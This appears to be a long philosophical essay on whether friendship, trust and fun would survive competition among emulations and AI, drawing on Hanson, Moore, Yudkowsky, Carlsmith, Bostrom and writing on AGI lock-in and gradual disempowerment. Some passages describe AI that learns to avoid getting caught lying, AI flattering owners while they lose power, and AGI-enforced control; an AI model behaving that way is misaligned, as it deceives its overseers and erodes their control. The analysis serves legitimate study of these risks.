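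That last remark is too sweeping, since people also look after strangers' children and the dying, but it does point to a gap in the optimistic argument. Cooperation is most useful with partners who can help or harm you, and much of the love people admire is for those who can do neither. Curiosity seems more likely to survive competition. Carlsmith points out that even agents who cared only about growth would have to keep learning in order to build spaceships and become more intelligent, and that competition among them might produce a changing variety of strategies, like an ecosystem.

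### Minds that start out human

Emulations would want friendship from the start because they are copies of people. The economist Robin Hanson imagined a society of them in *The Age of Em*, which Alexander discussed in *Book Review* (2016). In Hanson's forecast, employers copy the best workers as many times as they like, and the workers' wages fall to roughly the cost of the hardware they run on. Yet these workers can talk, play and fall in love much as their originals did.

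Friendship in this society would take strange forms. Most workers would be copies of a few exceptionally talented people, so someone might go to a bar where the barman and all the customers were other versions of themselves. Hanson expects the copies of each person to form a clan, which might share property and political representation. Alexander imagines these clans advising their members on romance, using records of how earlier couples from the same two clans had got on. Different running speeds could separate people more thoroughly than distance does. If one lover takes a job that runs at 10,000 times human speed and the other stays at 100, the faster one lives through a hundred evenings for every evening the slower one does.

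Employers could also let workers remember a rich social life without giving most of them time for one. Alexander describes a scheme in which a single emulation spends every day on holiday. Each morning the company makes a thousand copies of it, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. The copies start work refreshed, with memories of constant leisure, and about 99.9 per cent of the workforce is working at any moment. They all still feel friendship, but only the original, about one in a thousand, will see its friends again.

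Alexander's main criticism is that this arrangement wouldn't last, because employers would start editing the workers. Hanson himself suggested that engineers might be able to "greatly reduce natural human desires for sex", along with romantic attachment, without making workers less productive. He also suggested that many of the most productive workers would accept this. Alexander expects it to happen almost at once, followed by edits that act like a stimulant on selected parts of the brain, so that workers' minds never wandered from the task. Employers could also control workers' feelings of reward, so that workers wanted only to do their jobs. Even if 99 per cent of people found these edits horrifying, companies could copy the other 1 per cent.

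Alexander sees no interesting difference between these workers, once they have been edited enough, and what he calls an "Ascended Economy", in which nobody is left to benefit from production. In such an economy, a company run by algorithms makes batteries for lorries, which carry raw materials to other such companies, and banks lend to all of them. The economy could grow and even colonise space without serving any purpose outside itself.

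This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that starting with human minds will be enough. But the edits would spread only if they didn't make workers less productive, and nobody knows whether friendship could be removed without doing that. Surgeons who like each other may be quicker to point out each other's mistakes. Hanson's suggestion was about sex and romance, and Alexander's edits target wandering attention and the wish for leisure. Competition might therefore spare friendships between colleagues while removing those that take people away from work. Hanson doesn't regard the future he describes as a dystopia, because workers copied from people who love working would mostly be happy.

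Hanson also expected emulations to arrive before human-level AI, which now looks unlikely. The artificial minds that companies run in large numbers are language models, which somewhat resemble emulations because they learn from human writing. Millidge thinks this gives them a strong grasp of kindness, fairness and other cooperative values. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that imitating people makes language models less ruthless. But in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI means artificial superintelligence), he argues that an AI built to achieve results by any available means would turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". People pursue results too, but evolution gave them social instincts that restrain them, and Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how to build the equivalent.

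In the discussion below the essay, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To develop new science and technology, they would need some way to decide which ideas to keep. Byrnes expects that process to favour whatever gets results and gradually replace most of what the models had learned from people. One reader replied that humans sealed in the same world would also keep whatever worked, but their social instincts would stop them from becoming ruthless. The reader asked whether models could acquire those instincts by imitating people over long enough periods. Byrnes doubts that today's models can imitate even how a person changes over a month of study.

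## Whether a good future must keep these feelings

The argument's fourth premise is that friendship, trust and fun, or what they make possible, have a value their substitutes lack. If that were false, it would hardly matter whether competition removed them. Stories about cold futures make the premise look easier to defend than it is, because those futures usually also contain poverty, overwork or extinction, which a fair test has to leave out.

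### Two equally successful worlds

Imagine two worlds with a million inhabitants each. In both, everyone is rich, lives equally long and keeps every agreement. In the first, people cooperate because they are friends, or trust each other much as friends do, and they spend their evenings playing games. In the second, the inhabitants are conscious but feel no attachment to anyone, and they cooperate through smart contracts. They don't want company, so they are never lonely. If one of them falls ill, an insurer sends excellent nurses. They never play, since software does their exploring, but they enjoy music, sunlight and work that goes well, and they have exactly as much pleasure as people in the first world.

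Many people will prefer the friends' world. They may think that each inhabitant of the contract world has a worse life, or that the contract world is worse as a whole even though nobody in it is worse off. Philosophers use "well-being" for how well a life goes for the one living it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* points out that not everything good is good for someone. The serenity of a Vermeer painting, for example, is good, but it isn't good for the painting. "Welfarists" think that only well-being matters in the end, so they can prefer the friends' world only if the friends have more of it, which depends on what well-being is.

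### Four theories of well-being

Hedonists think that well-being consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, so on their view the two worlds are equally good, and a contract world with 1 per cent more pleasure would be better than the friends' world. The encyclopedia describes a soul waiting to be born that can choose either 80 years of fulfilling human life or the life of an oyster that feels faint pleasure for as long as the soul likes. If only the amount of pleasure counts, a long enough oyster life is the better choice. Many people say they would refuse it at any length, though a few accept the conclusion.

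John Stuart Mill tried to avoid this result by arguing that some pleasures are of higher quality than others. A follower of Mill could rank the pleasure of an old friendship above the pleasure of sunlight. But if the friendship ranks higher for a reason other than being more pleasant, then something besides pleasantness makes a life good, and the follower has given up hedonism.

Desire theorists think that people are well off when they get what they want. The contract minds get the music and reliable deals they want. The friends' desires are harder to satisfy, since friends quarrel, move away and die, so a desire theorist might even rank the contract world higher. Some versions of the theory count only what people would want if they knew all the facts. The encyclopedia describes a man who has lived in a monastery since early childhood and chooses to stay because he has no idea what life as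 a cook or gardener would be like. The contract minds may be equally ignorant of friendship, but learning all about it might not make them want it.

It may matter how the minds got their desires. Derek Parfit imagined a free drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving for itself every morning. Someone who took it would satisfy a strong desire every day, yet hardly anyone thinks this would improve their life. An employer who edited workers so that they wanted only to work would create and satisfy desires in much the same way. Desire theorists can explain what is wrong with both by giving priority to people's wishes about their lives as a whole. Someone who wants to go on loving their friends then has a reason to refuse the edit, but this doesn't help minds that never had that wish.

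Objective list theorists think that some things are good for people whatever they feel or want, and friendship is on most of their lists. Most of these theories therefore imply that the friends are better off than the contract minds. Critics call this elitist, because it implies that the contract minds are missing something they neither want nor would enjoy. On a compromise view, friendship benefits people only if they enjoy or want it. Forcing company on the contract minds would then do them no good, but the friends would still have better lives, because they have friendship and enjoy it.

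Perfectionists, who often follow Aristotle, think that a good life develops the nature of the being that lives it. If human nature includes a capacity for friendship, an emulation that has lost this capacity has a stunted life. But a mind built from scratch to make contracts may fulfil its nature perfectly by making them. Perfectionism about human nature therefore gives humans a reason to stay human, but it doesn't show that a different kind of mind has a worse life.

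Only objective list theorists clearly favour the friends' world whatever kind of mind lives in the other one. Like the other theorists, they must ultimately defend their view with considered judgements about particular cases. Philosophers have designed several imaginary cases to make those judgements more reliable.

### Nozick's experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick described a machine that could give people any experience they liked. Someone in the machine would think they were writing a great novel or making a friend, and wouldn't remember plugging in. If pleasure were all that mattered, people should want to plug in for life, but most say they wouldn't.

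People who refuse to enter an experience machine may have reasons unrelated to the value of reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that in one survey about a third of those who refused had rejected some part of the story, such as by worrying that the machine would break down. People also tend to prefer what they already have, which psychologists call status quo bias. In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, De Brigard (2010) tested for this by asking people to imagine that they were already in a machine and could leave. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) asked what would be best for a stranger called Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) changed the story so that Boris would be equally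 happy either way.

| Who is choosing, and what reality offers | Share choosing the machine |
|---|---|
| People imagining that they are outside the machine, with their own lives to go back to (Weijers) | 16% |
| People imagining that they are inside, with a prison cell waiting outside (De Brigard) | 87% |
| People imagining that they are inside, with a millionaire's life in Monaco waiting outside (De Brigard) | 50% |
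| People advising Boris, who would be much happier in the machine (Weijers) | 55% |
| People advising Boris, who would be equally happy either way (Rowland) | 10% |

Half of De Brigard's subjects turned down a life in Monaco, which suggests that attachment to a familiar life explains a good deal of the reluctance to plug in. But Rowland argues that many people care about both pleasure and reality, and give more weight to pleasure. That would explain why they choose the machine over a prison, and why 73 of 81 chose reality for Boris when it would leave him no less happy.

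Rowland's subjects were not given the option of answering that the two lives were equally good. Only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference, and most wrote that reality matters in itself, so adding that option would probably have changed little. A more serious objection is that Boris gave up nothing by choosing the real life, so even someone who thought there was only a 5 per cent chance that reality matters would choose it.

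The comparison between friends and contracts has the same weakness, because people can choose the friends' world without giving up any pleasure. A better test would make that world less pleasant. People who would still choose it with a tenth less pleasure must give friendship real weight, whereas people who would switch at any loss of pleasure were using friendship only to break a tie. Status quo bias is also hard to correct for, because everyone who takes the test has grown up in a world with friends. Minds that grew up without them would presumably choose contracts.

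Another important difference is that the machine's users are deceived about their lives and the contract minds are not. Shelly Kagan's example is closer to friendship. A businessman is happy because his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. In a second version he is just as happy, but they are all pretending for their own gain. Most people think the first life is better, which suggests that they want real affection as well as the feeling of having it. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who defend hedonism, reply to such comparisons that moral judgements may be distorting people's answers. In this case, people could be reacting to the family's dishonesty. The contract minds don't pretend to love anyone, so someone who objects only to the pretence has no reason to object to them.

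### Moore's test of isolation

G. E. Moore proposed a more direct way to find out what is good in itself. In *The Ideal*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore (1903) asks which things people would still judge to be good if they existed "in absolute isolation". This test excludes a thing's usefulness, since nothing else exists for it to affect. A universe containing only a wallet full of banknotes, for example, would be worth nothing. Moore thought two kinds of great good passed the test, personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty. He called the appreciation of one person's love for another "far the most valuable good we know".

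Moore then imagined a single person who spends eternity among beautiful scenery and admirable companions, all of them unreal. He judged this universe much worse than one in which the companions exist, partly because real companions would be good in themselves and partly because the person's beliefs would then be true.

This led Moore to think that a whole can be worth more than its parts added together. Suppose that two admirable minds are worth 10 each. As strangers they are worth 20, but if they know and love each other, the whole might be worth 50, with the extra 30 coming from the combination. Moore thought that an affectionate feeling has little or no value without an awareness of someone's good qualities, so a drug that made the strangers feel affectionate would not add the extra 30. By this reasoning, the contract world could contain minds as admirable as the friends' and as much pleasure,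 and still be much less valuable.

The main objection to the test is that isolating something may remove what makes it valuable. An old letter from a dead friend is precious because of who wrote it, but alone in the universe it would be a sheet of paper with marks on it. Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen argue in *A Distinction in Value* that things can be valuable for their own sake because of how they relate to other things. Moore's defenders could isolate the letter together with the friend and their history, but Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think this gets the explanation backwards, because that larger whole matters only because the letter does. The objection is less of a problem for friendship than for letters, since we can easily imagine a universe containing only two friends and everything they have been through together.

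The test's result also depends heavily on who performs it, and Moore did not always get the same answer. In *Principia Ethica* he judged that a beautiful world with no minds in it would be better than an ugly one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* notes that he implicitly gave this up in a later book, *Ethics*. His judgement about affection is more widely shared, but he had close friends. A contract mind who performed the same test might judge that two minds and a sound contract were enough.

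### Yudkowsky's argument that value is fragile

Moore's approach could show that a future without friendship would be worse. Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) defends a much more extreme claim about the loss of human values in general. Its argument has roughly four premises.

1. Human values have many parts, including a wish for variety, for contact with reality and for conscious experience.
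2. Some of these parts are essential, so a future that kept all the others and lost only one of these would be worth almost nothing.
3. Most possible minds would not share these parts, and a mind without them would see no mistake to correct.
4. Good things appear only when someone who values them acts to bring them about.

Yudkowsky concludes that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless whatever shapes it has inherited human values reliably and in detail.

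The examples all concern the second premise. A mind that lacked only boredom might replay one perfect experience forever. A mind that wanted pleasant feelings, but didn't care what they were about, might feel that it had helped a friend who didn't exist. A mind without consciousness might make real discoveries that nobody enjoyed, though Yudkowsky isn't certain such a mind is possible.

None of these examples describes the contract world, whose inhabitants are conscious, enjoy a variety of things and are not deceived. Yudkowsky says only that there is more than one value whose loss alone would be fatal, not that this is true of every value. He counts sympathy as essential in another essay, but anyone who thinks losing friendship would be as bad as losing consciousness needs a separate argument.

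The fourth premise also needs a qualification. Natural selection has no values, yet it produced love and friendship, so good things have appeared at least once without anyone trying to create them. Yudkowsky accepts this and calls it morally miraculous. The premise is more plausible for a future in which powerful minds deliberately arrange most of the matter within reach, because they would have little reason to leave room for another such accident.

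### Carlsmith's question about other people

In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), Carlsmith notes, following the researcher Katja Grace, that Yudkowsky's examples differ slightly from humans in rather special ways. The general conclusion requires a reason to think that almost any small difference in values would be disastrous.

The best reason Carlsmith has found is a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people aim at it. Friends who spend more hours together are usually closer, so hours are normally a fair measure of closeness. But a superintelligent AI that maximised the hours might lock every pair of friends in a room, because an AI that searches a huge range of possibilities will find cases where more time together doesn't mean a closer friendship.

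Carlsmith then asks why this reasoning would apply only to AI. Humans' values also differ slightly from one another's. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition of a perfect experience, or with life in an experience machine, either of which Yudkowsky thinks would ruin the future. Classical utilitarians want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, while negative utilitarians want only to minimise suffering. They agree on nearly every practical question today, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might empty it.

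Carlsmith says nobody has yet properly defended the convenient hypothesis that people would come to agree if they thought for long enough. Without it, a person who took the argument seriously might trust nobody else with the future. They might not even trust themselves after reading a book or falling in love, since either could change their values a little. Carlsmith presents this view to show where the premises lead if nobody modifies them. He does not hold it himself, and thinks a great many people would create something far better than a universe of paperclips.

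Most people would be glad to learn that the distant future contained friendship, whether the friends were honest critics or loyal allies. But if value is as fragile as the general argument implies, people who think the best friends are honest critics should regard a universe full of loyal allies as nearly worthless, and vice versa. So either small differences matter much less than the argument implies, or they matter only when somebody pushes a single idea to its limit. Carlsmith prefers to explain much of the problem in terms of power. People with different values already live together reasonably well, partly because none of them can rearrange the galaxies. He adds that dividing power is not enough by itself, because a lively society of minds that want only paperclips, staples and thumbtacks might also contain little of value.

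### No value, less value, or one good missing

People who say that a good future needs friendship may mean that a future without it would have no value, would have less value, or would lack one good thing among many. The last claim is much easier to defend, because it allows that other goods could make up for the loss. The table shows how the claims differ when the friends' world is given a value of 100. Its last column adds to the contract world a good worth 30 that humans have never had.

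| Role of friendship | Friends' world | Contract world | Contract world with a new good |
|---|---|---|---|
| It adds 20 to other goods worth 80 | 100 | 80 | 110 |
| It doubles the value of other goods worth 50 | 100 | 50 | 80 |
| Nothing has value without it | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The plain contract world ranks below the friends' world in all three rows, so the original comparison can't show which row is right. The rows differ on the future with the new good. If friendship is one good among many, that future is better than the friends' world. If friendship makes other things more valuable, as when people enjoy a concert more because they can discuss it with a friend, the new good has to be worth more than 50 to make up for the loss of friendship.

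Aristotle came close to the claim in the last row when he wrote that nobody would choose to live without friends, even with every other good, but he was describing people who would miss their friends. A contented hermit who studies birds for 40 years has a life that most people would consider worth living, and a million such lives would have some value. The claim that a friendless future would be worthless is therefore hard to believe unless that future has also lost other things, such as consciousness. The fourth premise requires only one of the weaker claims, but the conclusion that the future would be much poorer than the present also depends on how valuable friendship is and what might replace it.

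### Successors with goods of their own

Some people would welcome the contract minds. The roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's children in a 1988 book, and the computer scientist Richard Sutton has argued that people should prepare for AI successors instead of resisting them. Hanson, whose view Carlsmith discusses, complains that people who worry about AI treat it as alien and want too much control over what later generations will value. Human descendants may also hold values that would shock people today, as today's values would have shocked many people in the past.

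*Value is Fragile* includes an imaginary critic of this kind, who is happy to let beings quite unlike humans pursue their own goals. Yudkowsky replies that he would welcome them too, and hopes for a future full of strange beings with pleasures he couldn't begin to understand. But he points out that wanting such a future is a human value, and that a mind interested only in paperclips would do nothing to produce it. The critic has probably imagined successors who are conscious, curious and varied without noticing how much of this came from human preferences.

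This reply works against anyone who would accept any successor at all, but less well against someone who has looked closely at the contract world and likes it. Its inhabitants might enjoy things that humans can no more understand than a dog can understand chamber music. Moore accepted that something utterly unknown might be better than any good people know, but said they had no reason to suppose that it would be. On his view, anyone who proposes giving up affection for an unknown good has to explain why the future couldn't have both. Sometimes there may be an explanation, for instance if the new good required minds to merge. Without one, the possibility of unknown goods is a reason to let new kinds of mind exist, but not to let friendship disappear.

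### Jealousy and favouritism

Other opponents think these feelings do harm. Tooby and Cosmides expected that people who wish to be irreplaceable would be jealous of anyone with the same talents, and Donath noted that when jobs and loans are based on trust, they go to people who resemble those giving them out. In the contract world, nobody gets a job through a family friend or loses sleep over a friend inviting someone else to dinner.

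Friendship can exist without some of this harm. People differ a great deal in how jealous they are, and the least jealous don't seem to be worse friends. Removing all favouritism would be harder, because a friend who cares about you no more than about any stranger is like Stocker's hospital visitor. But rules can keep favouritism out of places where it does harm, for example by barring a judge from hearing her brother's case.

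Impartial people can also approve of partial feelings. Moore believed that everybody's good counts equally and that affection is among the greatest goods, so he could want everyone to have friends they favour. This argument is strongest where everyone has friends. If some people have many useful friends and others have none, an impartial observer might reasonably prefer people to rely on contracts rather than friendship, at least for jobs and loans.

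### Whether evolution undermines the judgement

People's confidence that friendship is valuable may be a product of evolution. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street challenges moral realism, the view that some things are valuable whatever anyone thinks of them. Street starts from the claim that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. The realist then has to choose between two answers.

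- If selection had nothing to do with the truth about value, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if it had led people to the right judgements.
- If selection favoured ancestors who recognised the truth about value, this is a scientific hypothesis, and there is a better one. People who thought they should help their friends had more surviving children because they helped their friends, whether or not the thought was true.

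Applied to the two worlds, this suggests that people would prefer the friends' world even if friendship had no value independent of their attitudes. This is a stronger challenge than the objection that friendship arose for practical reasons, because someone can accept that people care about friends for their own sake and still question why that should count as evidence about what is good.

Realists such as David Enoch reply that the coincidence may have an explanation. If survival, or something closely connected with it, is generally good, then selection would have led people towards some true judgements by leading them to value what helped them survive, without anyone having to detect the truth. Likewise, if affection is good and also helped groups survive, people would have come to value something that really is good. Street objects that this reply defends judgements about value by assuming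 one. Realists answer that people can't defend their eyesight without relying at some point on what they see, and that few people distrust their eyesight for that reason.

This argument is unresolved, but it threatens the fourth premise less than it may seem to. Street thinks that value depends on the attitudes of valuers, so friendship really is valuable for people who care about it after careful thought. She rejects the idea of a standard outside all minds by which the contract world could be worse. On her view, humans would have good reason to prevent that world, even though its inhabitants, once they existed, would have no reason to regret it.

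De Lazari-Radek and Singer use evolutionary arguments more selectively. They argue that selection easily explains why people favour their relatives and friends but not why some people believe that everyone's good matters equally, so the impartial belief is more trustworthy. This argument would undermine the idea that people ought to favour their friends, but a life with friends could still be better than a life without them. De Lazari-Radek and Singer still think that pain is bad, even though selection also explains why people hate it.

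### Cohen's case for keeping what exists

In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), the philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people who value something have a reason to keep that very thing, even if they could exchange it for something somewhat better. If they would swap it whenever something better came along, they value only the quality it has. This kind of conservatism can support keeping friendship even if its replacement would be somewhat better.

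Cohen distinguished two ways of valuing a particular thing. People can value it as the valuable thing it is, as they might value an old building, or because of their own history with it. Cohen valued a worn pencil eraser in the second way: he had owned it for decades and would not have exchanged it for a new one. Friends usually value each other in both ways. If someone offered to replace your oldest friend with a slightly kinder and funnier person, you would not feel you had to compare the two before refusing.

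A conservative of this kind could keep the friends' world, worth 100 in the table, and turn down the contract world, worth 110. Cohen didn't think this preference should always win, so an alternative worth 1,000 might justify the change. He also made an exception for injustice, which nobody has a reason to conserve, so his argument would protect friendship but not the old boys' network.

Cohen's view also suggests a different reading of the experience machine results. If he is right, the preference for the status quo, which psychologists call a bias, is partly reasonable. People who imagine staying in a machine they have always lived in may be loyal to the only life they know. Preferring a thing just because it is already there, whatever it is like, is still a bias.

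Cohen's argument applies only to valuable things that already exist. It supports keeping present friendships, and perhaps the human practice of friendship, but gives no reason to create new friends on an empty planet. If the feelings had been gone for a thousand years, it would give no reason to bring them back. By then it might even support the contract minds, who could say they wanted to keep their world as it was because it was valuable.

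### What exactly would need keeping

A future could keep human emotions as they are, including their jealousy, their limits and their dependence on a human body. Moore would have had some sympathy with this, since he thought the most valuable affection includes appreciating a person's looks, words and gestures. Cohen's argument also partly supports it. But people have changed what they expect of friendship before. Silver found that many older societies honoured friends for protecting and providing for each other, and a rule that kept friendship exactly as it was then would have prevented the modern ideal.

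Keeping the capacity for friendship doesn't seem to be enough. A mind could have that capacity and never love anyone, and it is hard to see what good the capacity would do by itself. For Moore, the value lay in appreciating someone's good qualities with an appropriate emotion, and a mind that never loved anyone wouldn't do that. An unused capacity is valuable mainly because it leaves a choice open. The contract minds could better judge their own world if they were able to make a friend and find out what friendship is like.

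The remaining possibility is to keep whatever does the job of these feelings in a very different kind of mind. What could do that job depends on what the job is. If friendship's job is to make people keep promises and help in emergencies, a contract and a good hospital can do it, and the contract world has lost nothing. If its job is to connect two beings who care about each other for their own sakes, know each other well and choose to spend time together, a contract can't do it, but a mind quite unlike a human one might. Such a mind might have no racing heart or lump in its throat, but on Moore's view it would still need to feel something, because knowing a friend's good qualities is worth little without an appropriate emotion.

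The same approach gives different answers for trust and fun. A very different mind would keep what is valuable in trust if it could recognise goodwill in others and respond to it, even if it never felt nervous about betrayal. To keep fun, it would have to enjoy being absorbed in things it didn't need to do. It might not need boredom if it could keep finding new things to enjoy without the discomfort that drives humans to look for them.

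## What it would take to preserve these values, and the risks

If minds without friendship, trust or fun would win an open competition, anyone who wants to keep these things must change either the competitors or the rules. Bostrom considered both and concluded that only some form of worldwide control could work in the long run. Such control might be worse than the problem it solves, so smaller measures are worth considering even if they are less certain to succeed.

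### Keeping out minds without these values

The simplest plan is to prevent such minds from ever appearing. Emulations could prevent copying errors, but new kinds of mind can also come from combining parts of old ones, adding an ability, or growing up and learning. Nobody could predict all the results. Bostrom thinks a society that wanted to be safe might have to ban personal experiments and social change altogether, and calls such a world "fossilized". The ban would also come too late, because some people already have the preferences it was meant to keep out, and there is no ethical way to get rid of them.

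This preventive plan targets the argument's third premise, that competition removes drives that use resources but no longer bring an advantage. It would keep competitors to those drives from arising, but it would also remove most of the novelty that makes life fun. Bostrom would use prevention only as a supplement, for example through laws against building powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values.

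### Taxing the friendless

Bostrom's other option is to change which agents succeed. Laws and customs already affect this in every society. A ban on outsourcing mental work to mindless services would protect eudaemonic agents such as the sociable traders, but it would be wasteful, because such services do many jobs best. He prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic agents, so that people would outsource only where it brought the greatest returns. Many mindless agents would do no harm, and robots that owned property might even make eudaemonic agents wealthier in total, though with a smaller share of all wealth.

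The tax could be small, as the example of the emulated coffee traders shows. Suppose sociable and friendless traders are equally common, a sociable trader earns 100 per generation and a friendless one earns 101, and each type grows in proportion to what it keeps. If every friendless trader pays 0.5 to a sociable one, both keep 100.5 and the two types grow at the same rate. But the tax office would have to tell them apart. A friendless trader could collect the subsidy by hosting dinners it didn't enjoy, and competition would then favour traders that imitate friendship well.

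Bostrom gives three reasons why friendship might need a subsidy even though people who value it can spend their own money on it.

- Property may not be secure. Powerful agents could rob eudaemonic ones openly, or persuade governments to pass laws that favour them. Even perfect enforcement would not protect resources in space that nobody owns yet.
- Values may drift. If one sociable trader in a thousand turned friendless in each generation and none turned back, only about a quarter would still be sociable after 1,390 generations, even without any competition.
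- The survival of friendship in the far future is a public good, so people acting separately would spend too little on it.

### Bostrom's case for a singleton

This tax would stop selection among traders within a country, but selection among countries would have the same effect. Traders in a country with the tax would grow by 100.5 on average, while those in a neighbouring country with no tax and only friendless traders would grow by 101. If the two countries started out equal, the neighbour would be about a thousand times as large after 1,390 generations, which is less than four years of daily copying.

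Bostrom argues that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution in the long run, because it would have no neighbours outside its tax system. It could be a world government, but also a stable alliance, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code so widely shared that people enforced it themselves. It might leave most of life alone and intervene only against threats to its basic rules. To keep distant colonies loyal, it could give every colonist a fundamental desire to obey those rules, and put off settling space widely until it knew how to do this reliably.

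A singleton would make the third premise false everywhere at once. Bostrom recommends one only if the future would otherwise go badly, and admits that it could increase the risk of a permanent global tyranny.

### What control could destroy

Carlsmith gives these dangers more attention. If no agreement can restrain power-maximising agents, someone would have to stop them from arising or becoming too strong, perhaps by limiting reproduction, military power, new technology and the settlement of space. He compares this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. The controllers might suppress a new kind of mind before it had done anything wrong, and that mind might have had valuable friendships of its own.

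Control could also lead to stagnation, as when guilds and monopolies keep out newcomers and get worse at their work. Even under control, officials would compete for promotion and ideas for followers, and any of these contests could favour people who had come to want power for its own sake. Carlsmith still thinks the best futures would probably require considerable limits on power-maximising agents, but he warns against comparing open competition with an ideal version of control that may be impossible to achieve.

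Suppose open competition has a 20 per cent chance of ruining the future. A singleton would remove that danger but might become a permanent tyranny, which would be equally bad. The singleton would be worth creating if the chance of tyranny were 5 per cent, but not if it were 25 per cent. Nobody has a good estimate of either risk.

### Keeping values without freezing them

Past tyrannies ended partly because rulers died and their successors wanted something else. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, explains how artificial general intelligence (AGI) might remove this limit by letting a dominant government lock in a constitution.

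1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing it.
2. It gives the AGI enough power to do so, for instance through police and military robots that obey the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that nobody can easily destroy it.
4. It reloads the original from time to time to check that later versions still have the same goals.

This would be like asking James Madison and Alexander Hamilton in person what the American constitution meant. It could protect friendship from drift for millions of years, but it would protect a cruel constitution just as well. Rulers might also design their citizens to approve of them, and would then not need to spy on anyone. Even without a dictator, parents who chose their children's values could end the moral progress that comes from children disagreeing with their parents.

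Forethought adds that temporary control can become permanent. A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to secure itself for another twenty, and then use those twenty to gain another forty. A few minimal rules that everybody accepts at first could become entrenched in the same way, so anyone who grants emergency powers to protect friendship should worry about how those powers will be used later.

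The essay borrows a definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which values become locked in when the range of values that powerful agents might ever adopt becomes much smaller. By that definition, any reliable way of keeping friendship locks something in. But a law requiring every mind to have human friendships, jealousy included, would settle far more than a law against removing another mind's capacity for friendship without consent. The second law would keep friendship possible while letting friends work out new ways of living together.

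Bostrom suggests that individuals could do something similar through what he calls a safety pact. Before modifying its own mind, an emulation could appoint agents it trusted, perhaps including a copy of itself, to reverse the change if its earlier self would not have approved. A trader who lost all interest in friends after an upgrade could then have that interest restored. This would weaken the third premise by slowing the drift that competition acts on. But agents with the old values might also reverse a real improvement that the earlier self could not appreciate.

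In January 2026 Forethought introduced the word "viatopia" for a society that is on course for a nearly ideal future without having decided what that future is. People can recognize that some steps would help even if they don't know what the best future looks like. Keeping friendship fits this approach because a society can give it up later, but minds that have lost all interest in it may never want it back.

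Waiting has risks too. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue in *Beyond existential risk* that people can affect the long-term future by influencing which values, institutions and distributions of power become locked in, as well as by preventing existential catastrophes. If so, people who avoid locking anything in may leave the decision to others who are less careful.

### Institutions that still need people

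The coffee economy serves its customers partly because it needs them. Most people can afford coffee because somebody needs their work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of what people like about economies, governments and cultures depends on needs of this kind. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even dictators have to keep some people reasonably content. Countries that live off oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. Harmful customs have limits too, because communities that take them too far tend to fail.

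AI could remove companies' and governments' need for people without any AI system seizing power. They would replace people because it was cheaper, and those that refused would fall behind. Employers that needed only software would no longer have to accommodate workers' wish for company and free evenings. AI companions could meanwhile give people less reason to keep up their friendships.

Kulveit and colleagues consider requiring human oversight of important decisions, restricting what AI systems may own, and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation. The argument's second premise is that substitutes can do the practical work of the drives more cheaply. Rules that reserve work for people counter this by forbidding some of the substitution. Society would lose the output that AI would have produced, and some people would spend their days in jobs a machine could do better. The researchers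 expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. The more people lose under a rule, the more reason they have to get round it, and countries without the rule gain an advantage. Government payments would not fully solve the problem either, because people would depend on a state that no longer needed them.

They also suggest AI delegates, which would represent people's interests and work as fast as the systems they dealt with. Delegates would not keep human work useful, but they could give people without useful work, who lose out under the third premise, some power to defend their way of life. People would have to trust the delegates, and might lose the habit of acting for themselves.

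*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that people could keep control without working. They would still own the companies and could tax AI income at more than 50 per cent. If engineers learned to make AI systems reliably honest and helpful, those systems would also warn their owners before the owners lost power. The leaders of a few countries and companies would have strong reasons to listen and would be few enough to reach an agreement. The essay therefore predicts that power will end up with a small group of people rather than with no one. It estimates that a future where everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

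This is a good reply to the claim that nobody would remain in charge, but it is less comforting for anyone who isn't one of the few owners. The owners could keep their own friends and long dinners, while other people's would depend on the owners' generosity. The essay also describes how its reply could fail. People might come to prefer AI systems that flattered them and played down what they were losing, and those who handed over the most control might gain money and status. Their values would then spread, even as humanity's share of resources shrank.

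Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such gradual scenarios leave out resistance. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and sometimes reverse a trend, often before a technology has had its full effect. Some would presumably fight for their friendships once they saw them disappearing. Resistance makes a smooth decline less likely, but Jedlička also expects serious social conflict, and a frightened society might accept the kind of control that worries Carlsmith.

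### Leaving some of the deal to trust

Technology could supplement trust, as Donath hopes, if contracts left some room for goodwill. Two coffee traders could let a smart contract secure 80 per cent of a cargo's value and rely on each other's honesty for the rest. A cheat could then hurt a partner without ruining them, and an honest delivery would again be evidence of character. The second premise would also fail, because the contract would only partly replace trust.

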